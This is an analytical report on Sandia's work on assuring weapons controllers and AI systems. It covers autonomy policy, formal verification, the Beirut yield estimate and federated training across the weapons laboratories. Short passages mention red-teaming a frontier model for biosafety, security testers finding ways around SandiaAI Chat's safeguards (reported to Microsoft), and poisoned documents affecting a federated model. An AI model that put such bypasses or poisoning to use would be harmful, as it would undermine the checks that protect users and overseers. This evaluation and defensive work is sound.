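Sandia has also tested autonomy on the ground. Its LDRD report for 2025 describes a four-legged robot that maps a building by the objects in it, which it recognises again by type, colour, shape and size. The method worked about as well as traditional mapping and used much less memory, though the report gives no figures. The researchers designed it for places with little structure and little training data, such as the scene of an accident.

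### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The main objection to autonomy in weapons is that the law of war requires human judgment, for example when an attacker must decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Human Rights Watch (2023) takes this view and criticises US policy for allowing the development of autonomous weapons to continue. Better test results would not fully answer the objection, because it concerns who makes the decision as well as how often the decision is right.

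The Department of Defense's current policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The hardware and software must undergo rigorous verification and validation, and the whole system must undergo realistic testing. Together with training and doctrine, these measures must provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon, but the directive sets no failure rate or number of tests. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme.

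The directive's requirements depend partly on whether a weapon counts as autonomous. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, 2023). A vehicle that corrects its own course towards such a target would probably fall into this category. It would still have to meet the requirements for testing and human judgment, but might not need the senior review.

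"Appropriate" still lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would make the requirements more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the department record failures and near misses, and that testers check that systems work against adversaries who adapt. The department's budget request, however, proposed cutting the operational testing office by two-thirds. The draft was not yet law in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include such safeguards in the defence bill.

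### Why nobody can test every state

DAHCS addresses the directive's verification requirement, but only for conventional electronics. The seven-year, $45 million campaign covers controllers in nuclear weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and individual pieces of critical infrastructure, such as nuclear power generators.

Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) says that engineers cannot test digital devices as they test analogue ones, partly because a modern chip has more possible states than the observable universe has particles. Each bit of memory doubles the number of states, so 266 bits, or about 34 bytes, have roughly 10^80 states, a common estimate of the number of particles.

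The other reason is that digital devices can behave discontinuously. If a beam holds 100 kg and 200 kg, an engineer can be fairly sure that it holds 150 kg. The engineer can't make the same inference about a digital device between two tested states, because changing a single bit can send the program down a different path.

Formal verification, which proves properties of a design mathematically, matters most for requirements that something must never happen. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues point out in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* that testing can show that a device functions but not that it will never fail. Formal verification can rule out failures if the mathematical model matches the device. Sandia's devices are often simpler than commercial ones, which makes proof more practical, although the requirements are stricter.

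### Assurance cases, insiders and deadlines

DAHCS organises its evidence into assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Suppose the claim is that a satellite will always turn on its transmitter after leaving the rocket. Engineers might divide this into three smaller claims: the program always reaches the instruction to transmit, the chip carries out the program correctly, and nobody has altered either one. A proof could support the first claim, hardware tests could support the second, and comparing the installed program with the original could support the third. A reviewer can then see which part of the argument is weakest and what further evidence would help.

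The campaign considers two threat models, both concerned with a controller failing to function. The first covers errors and unexpected behaviour without an intelligent adversary. The second assumes an adversary with the resources of a state and access to at most one insider. The insider may be a person or something digital, such as a corrupted compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions). The white paper also counts a manufacturing defect or an overstressed part as an insider.

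A test team will use assurance cases to measure progress in three scenarios:

- **Rapid reassessment:** after a technical surprise, such as a new threat or a failed test, produce an updated judgment and proposed actions within two weeks.
- **Rapid build:** build a controller with changed requirements within six months, with as much assurance as the time allows.
- **100% solution:** try to build a completely secure and assured controller at any cost. The team assumes this is impossible.

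The deadlines matter because current methods are slow and depend heavily on individual experts. The campaign's goal is to improve the time, cost or complexity of analysis at least a hundredfold. The test team may also try the tools on hidden controllers, much as machine-learning researchers test a model on held-back data.

### Results on a satellite and a faster proof

Most of the projects share a small satellite experiment, SIDLOC, which launched in July 2024 and broadcast a radio signal to test a new way to identify and locate satellites. Its designs are public, so researchers can discuss it openly. Sandia National Laboratories' *Research Roadmap & Testbed* lists two physical builds of the key circuit boards, a model of the intended operation, and a partly finished emulation.

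The 2025 results are mostly early tools and models. Researchers modelled SIDLOC's functions over its lifetime as a state machine, a list of the states it can be in and what moves it from one to another. They are now adding attackers to the model. Another team is adapting attack graphs, developed for computer networks in the 1990s, to trace how an attacker could move through a system's hardware and software and to identify which fixes would block several routes. A platform called TRACE estimates likely attack sequences and ranks possible fixes. The LDRD report gives no results for the three scenarios.

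The most concrete result comes from a project led by John Bender, which developed a way to prove requirements for individual components and ensure that they still hold when the components are combined. Ten components with 1,000 states each have up to 10^30 combined states, but engineers who can examine the components separately have only 10,000 states to check. The separate proofs hold for the assembled system only if it satisfies the assumptions behind each one. A proof about a valve controller, for example, might assume that a sensor reading arrives every second.

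On one "mission system", an analysis that had run out of memory after eight hours took one minute with the new method. That is at least 480 times faster, exceeding the campaign's goal of a hundredfold speedup. But this is a single example, and Sandia does not identify the system or the property that the team proved, so outsiders cannot tell how typical the gain is. The team is moving its tools into the software suite of the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme.

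Another project, STRATA, uses large language models to build models of systems and look for unexpected vulnerabilities. The AI helps produce the evidence, but the system being assessed is still a conventional controller. The LDRD report describes large savings in time and resources without giving figures, and it does not explain how the team checks the models. These checks matter because a proof about a model that omits a connection gives little assurance about the real device. SIDLOC would be well suited to measuring such errors because researchers could compare a generated model with the public designs and the physical boards.

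### Extending the methods to learned components

Assurance cases should extend to learned components fairly easily, because they can combine any kind of evidence. An argument about a neural network could include test results, uncertainty estimates and red-team findings, although someone would still have to decide how much confidence this evidence justifies as a whole. Attack graphs could include poisoning training data or replacing a model file as steps in an attack. The two-week reassessment would also be useful for a system whose owners retrain it regularly.

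Proof is harder to extend to neural networks, because engineers often train a network when they cannot write the exact specification that a conventional controller can have. They can still prove properties of the conventional parts around the network. In Coletti and colleagues' aircraft, they could prove that the controller never commands a roll of more than 45 degrees, whatever the network outputs. But the policies that circled their targets would also meet that requirement, even though they rarely arrived, and DAHCS is meant to prevent such failures to function.

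## Generative AI at Sandia and the testing of frontier models

Developers cannot list everything a large language model should refuse to help with, so evaluators learn about its dangers mainly by trying to elicit them, as in red-teaming. In a list of accomplishments, Sandia National Laboratories reports that a joint team with Lawrence Livermore carried out a red-teaming pilot on a large language model, focused on biosafety. The pilot involved the AI Safety Institute, then the Department of Commerce's body for testing advanced AI, and responded to a request in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

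Sandia's two-sentence account of the pilot omits the model, method, findings and date. It appears between entries from December 2024 and February 2025, so the pilot may have taken place that winter. Sandia calls the pilot successful, which could mean that the team elicited dangerous answers, that the model did not produce them, or only that the exercise was completed. The subject is also slightly unclear, because "biosafety" usually refers to accidents with dangerous organisms, while red teams more often look for deliberate misuse, which is a matter of biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) uses the word "biosecurity", so the pilot probably concerned misuse.

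Evaluators have good reason to keep successful prompts secret, but they could still publish how long the testers worked, whether the model had its usual safeguards, and whether its answers went beyond what a search engine would find. Los Alamos National Laboratory disclosed more about a planned evaluation with OpenAI, which would measure how much ChatGPT-4o helps experts complete standard, harmless laboratory tasks.

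### Who tests models for nuclear risk

Nuclear risk seems a more natural subject for Sandia than biology. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on national security, NNSA leads the US government's testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) for nuclear and radiological risk. The page does not name any laboratory. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it was working with NNSA and the national laboratories on a tool to detect when an AI system is giving out dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) quotes the company as explaining that such information is too sensitive for a private firm to evaluate easily on its own. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said which laboratories took part.

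Soon after the 2024 memorandum, the Department of Commerce announced the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings agencies together to test AI for national security risks. Nothing public appears to name Sandia as a member. The Trump administration later renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Center and its British counterpart access to their models, and CyberScoop reports that the government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes further agreements that let the Center evaluate models before release. Public accounts of the Center's work do not name Sandia either.

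The biosafety pilot is therefore the only public evidence that ties Sandia by name to government testing of a frontier model. The lack of other public evidence is only a weak reason to doubt that Sandia has a larger role, because checking whether a chatbot's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct requires classified knowledge, and NNSA has little reason to disclose who does it.

### A chatbot for 10,000 employees

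Sandia has published more about SandiaAI Chat, a language model it uses itself. It is a separate copy of ChatGPT in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud. Employees can ask it about some sensitive but unclassified matters, because neither Microsoft nor OpenAI receives the questions or answers. This removes one of the objections in the TCMM's scoring of ChatGPT.

According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, the project began in late October 2023, with 27 business days of development and six months of testing before employees got access in early May 2024. Those dates leave closer to five months for testing, unless it overlapped with development. The team followed the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. A federal official at the Sandia Field Office approved the documented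 tests within two weeks.

The tests that Sandia describes mostly concern capacity and security. In four rounds, growing numbers of people submitted the same questions at once to make sure that the system could serve up to 20,000 users. The developers added delays too short to notice to keep Sandia within Microsoft's usage limits. Cybersecurity staff tried to break in and to get the model to answer forbidden questions, such as how to build a dirty bomb. They found a few ways around the safeguards and reported them to Microsoft. Sandia's staff review any request that the filters flag as abuse. At the time of the announcement, every flagged request had been a false alarm, but that count excludes any abuse that the filters missed.

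Sandia does not describe any test of whether the chatbot's answers were right. Erica Grong, who managed the project's risks, said the team had no list of specific uses in mind, which would have made such a test hard to design. Both the TCMM and Sandia's red-teaming procedure start by establishing what the system is for. Staff used the chatbot for code, emails and their own performance reviews, where a person can usually spot a bad answer before it does much harm. But with more than 10,000 users, some will have asked it questions whose answers they could not check.

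### Checking answers against known facts

Sandia has grouped its generative AI research in an institute called BANYAN, funded by NNSA and the laboratory's own LDRD program. Sandia's *BANYAN* lists projects on writing code for parallel computers, on training models with the chip companies Cerebras and NVIDIA, and on a model that handles several kinds of data for nuclear deterrence work. The description of the last project mentions stronglinks, safety devices that isolate a weapon's firing electronics until they receive the correct signal.

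The project closest to assurance is PARADIGM. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *PARADIGM*, it aims to increase trust in generative models by estimating the uncertainty of their predictions and by joining them to a symbolic reasoning engine, which applies explicit rules and facts from human experts. A related patent filing from February 2025 describes the use of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a valve and the alloy it contains. Software can give a language model the relevant links before it answers, then compare the answer with the graph. The software can catch an error if the model names a different alloy, but not if the valve is missing from the graph. It would also treat an expert's mistake in the graph as correct. Sandia does not appear to have published error rates for the method.

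### Estimating the Beirut explosion

A more detailed public test of generative AI as evidence concerns the explosion in the port of Beirut on August 4, 2020, which killed about 220 people. Patel, Krofcheck and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation*, estimated its yield, the energy it released, in kilotons of TNT. Yield estimates also help verify bans on nuclear tests. The port had stored about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which the team took to set an upper limit of 2.75 kilotons. Like PARADIGM, the work addresses uncertainty, but it checks the model's output statistically rather than with a knowledge graph.

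The team combined seismic recordings, the size of the crater, satellite radar images and 685 panoramic street photographs. For each photograph, Gemma 3, a Google model that can read images, gave a probability for each of nine damage levels, from none to complete destruction. Each level corresponds to a range of blast pressures, and pressure falls with distance in a known way, so damage at a known location implies a range of possible yields. One difficulty is that 447 of the photographs were taken in October, after two months of cleanup.

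An ordinary Bayesian analysis multiplies the evidence from all four sources. Patel and colleagues instead raised each source's contribution to a power:

p(Y | data) ∝ π(Y) · L₁^γ₁ · L₂^γ₂ · L₃^γ₃ · L₄^γ₄

Y is the yield, π(Y) represents what the team assumed about it beforehand, and each L is the probability of one source's data if the yield were Y. The exponents γ are weights between 0 and 1. If the crater data are 16 times as probable at 0.4 kilotons as at 1 kiloton, a weight of one quarter reduces that factor to 2. The analysis estimates the weights together with the yield, so a source that fits the model badly counts for less. Patel and colleagues call these "trust weights", but the term describes data, not a user's state of mind.

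| Source | Most likely yield (kt) | 95% interval (kt) | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic recordings | 0.34 | 0.16–0.71 | 0.28 |
| Crater | 0.34 | 0.11–1.06 | 0.34 |
| Photographs rated by AI | 0.28 | 0.03–1.97 | 0.22 |
| Satellite radar | 0.26 | 0.02–2.08 | 0.15 |
| All four combined | 0.34 | 0.11–1.00 | – |

The paper's headline figure of 0.34 to 0.48 kilotons runs from the most likely value to the mean, while the much wider interval in the table shows the uncertainty. Combining the sources did not make that interval narrower than the one from the seismic data alone, because the weights have to add up to 1 and four sources together therefore count as roughly as much evidence as one. This cautious choice kept the intervals reliable in the team's simulations when a source was biased.

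The photographs add little information about the yield, since on their own they are compatible with almost any yield up to 2 kilotons. The wide interval makes this clear, which is a strength of the method. But the estimate does not show whether Gemma rated the damage correctly, and Patel and colleagues accept that operational use would require sets of expert-rated images.

The agreement between the seismic and crater estimates, which the team finds particularly compelling, is more fragile than it looks. The seismic estimate uses a magnitude of 4.5, which came from neural networks trained mostly on underground nuclear tests. According to the same paper, seismic networks recorded magnitudes of 3.3 to 3.9, and even 3.9 would give a yield of only about 0.06 kilotons in the paper's formula. The crater estimate uses a formula equivalent to Y = (D/100)³, where Y is the yield in kilotons and D is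 the diameter in metres. The team measured an ellipse equivalent to a circle 71 metres across, which gives 0.36 kilotons, but elsewhere the paper describes a crater 140 metres across, which would give 2.7 kilotons.

Most independent estimates are higher than the headline figure. *Explosion analysis from images* (2020) lists several, including 0.8 to 1.1 kilotons from Germany's geological institute, a best value of 0.5 based on the blast's arrival times in social-media videos, and two best values near 0.65. In *Beirut explosion* (2020), Aouad, Chemissany and colleagues tracked the fireball in six phone videos and found a yield below the headline figure, at 0.2 ± 0.08 kilotons. Patel and colleagues incorrectly list that study's estimate as 0.5 to 1.1.

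Some of the spread in the estimates may come from measuring the blast at different distances. Aouad and colleagues argue that the Beirut blast resembled a larger TNT explosion when measured from farther away. Sandia's 95% interval contains nearly all the best estimates, but it is too wide to show whether the yield was nearer 0.2 or 1 kiloton.

### One model from three laboratories' data

In Chandler, another BANYAN project, Sandia is leading the three nuclear weapons laboratories in trying federated learning, which trains one model on data kept in several places. Commercial language models contain little information about nuclear weapons work because the documents are not on the internet. The laboratories cannot easily share these documents even with each other, and a system that looks up documents to answer questions would need access to all of them.

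Each laboratory starts with the same model, trains its copy on its own documents, and sends out the updated weights. The documents never leave their site. The software then averages the three sets of weights. If all sites count equally, a weight of 0.2 at one site, 0.3 at another and 0.4 at the third becomes 0.3. Every laboratory starts the next round from the average. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* reports that the laboratories have a working prototype and a memorandum of understanding that covers the transfer of weights.

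*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes a test of the method that began with Meta's open Llama 3 models and used about 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of public scientific papers, split three ways. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 28 hours across the three sites, compared with 45 hours with all the data in one place. The federated run of the 70-billion-parameter model was still unfinished in August 2026. Longer and more complicated runs fail more often, partly because the sites have to stay synchronised even though they exchange weights only occasionally.

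Public papers were used so that the federated model's quality could be compared with that of a model trained on everything at once. Carlson's slides give training times but no quality scores, so any loss of accuracy from federation is not public. The laboratories' real data may be harder to handle because the amounts are uneven. Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens.

Even if documents never leave a laboratory, a model trained on them can reveal their contents, because language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them. Sandia Lab News lists preventing this as continuing research. For example, if the model had memorised part of a Livermore report, a Sandia engineer with permission to use the model, but not to read the report, might get the passage by asking the right question. Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, says the agency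 needs to be able to train repeatedly on classified data. Leaks would be more serious if it gained that ability. Averaging also gives every site influence over the shared model, so poisoned documents at one laboratory could affect the other two, whose staff could not inspect those documents.

### Sandia in the Genesis Mission

Carlson's team is now adapting the federated software to train large models of physical processes for the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI and supercomputers. President Trump launched the programme in November 2025. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports about $293 million in available research funding. By October 2026, the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*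 (2026). In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Under Secretary Darío Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* describes the laboratory's part in the mission as of July 2026. Four of the six projects it leads concern materials for fusion reactors, mapping critical minerals during drilling, aerosols and clouds, and underground energy systems. A fifth will build a model of complex flows, such as wind and combustion, that is consistent with physical laws and estimates its own uncertainty.

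The remaining project, Agent Bayes, would automate part of what Patel and colleagues did by hand for Beirut: choosing a statistical model, comparing it with others and working out the uncertainty. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside the Genesis Mission's first cohort*, reports that the team has nine months and $500,000 to $750,000. To win a second phase worth at least $6 million, its agent has to outperform both a simple use of existing AI and existing statistical software on its standard settings. Tommie Catanach, who leads the project, expects this to be difficult in nine months. Outperforming both would not show that a scientist without statistical training could tell when the agent had chosen a bad model.

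### Aires Tide

Sandia's most visible Genesis result is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on its way to a target. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) reports that the weapons laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant designed, built and tested several versions between October 2025 and March 2026, work that would normally take about two years. AI tools helped design the internal structure, place the sensors and power connections, and improve resistance to heat and stress. A 3D printer made the 11-foot metal body in less than six days.

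According to NNSA (2026), the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with traditional manufacturing. Going from two years to five months is only about a fivefold speedup, so NNSA may be using a different baseline. The agency also says that human judgment stayed "firmly at the center". Daniel Turner, who leads the project at Sandia, described the process more concretely in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. An engineer might ask for a structure that holds a payload in place without getting too hot, and the AI would run the laboratories' simulations, compare the results and present several options.

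With this arrangement, the design is only as good as the simulations. Searching through many designs can increase the effect of simulation errors, since a design may rank first because the simulation underestimates its heat or stress. The PCMM grades the evidence for simulations of this kind, but Sandia does not appear to have published an assessment for Aires Tide.

The physical tests included wind-tunnel runs and two drops of smaller versions of the vehicle from a balloon at about 32,000 feet over Utah in May 2026. Sensors recorded shock and vibration, the team recovered one of the dropped vehicles, and NNSA called both flights successful. The drops cannot have tested the design against the heat of a weapon's flight, because even without air resistance an object falling from that height would reach only about 440 metres per second. That is roughly a quarter of the speed of the vehicles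 in Sandia's hypersonics campaign.

Aires Tide is a demonstrator that Sandia does not intend to produce, so the tests did not have to justify relying on it. They could still provide evidence about the design method. The laboratories have the simulations' predictions and the sensors' readings, and publishing a comparison of the two would let outsiders judge how far to trust the next design the AI proposes.
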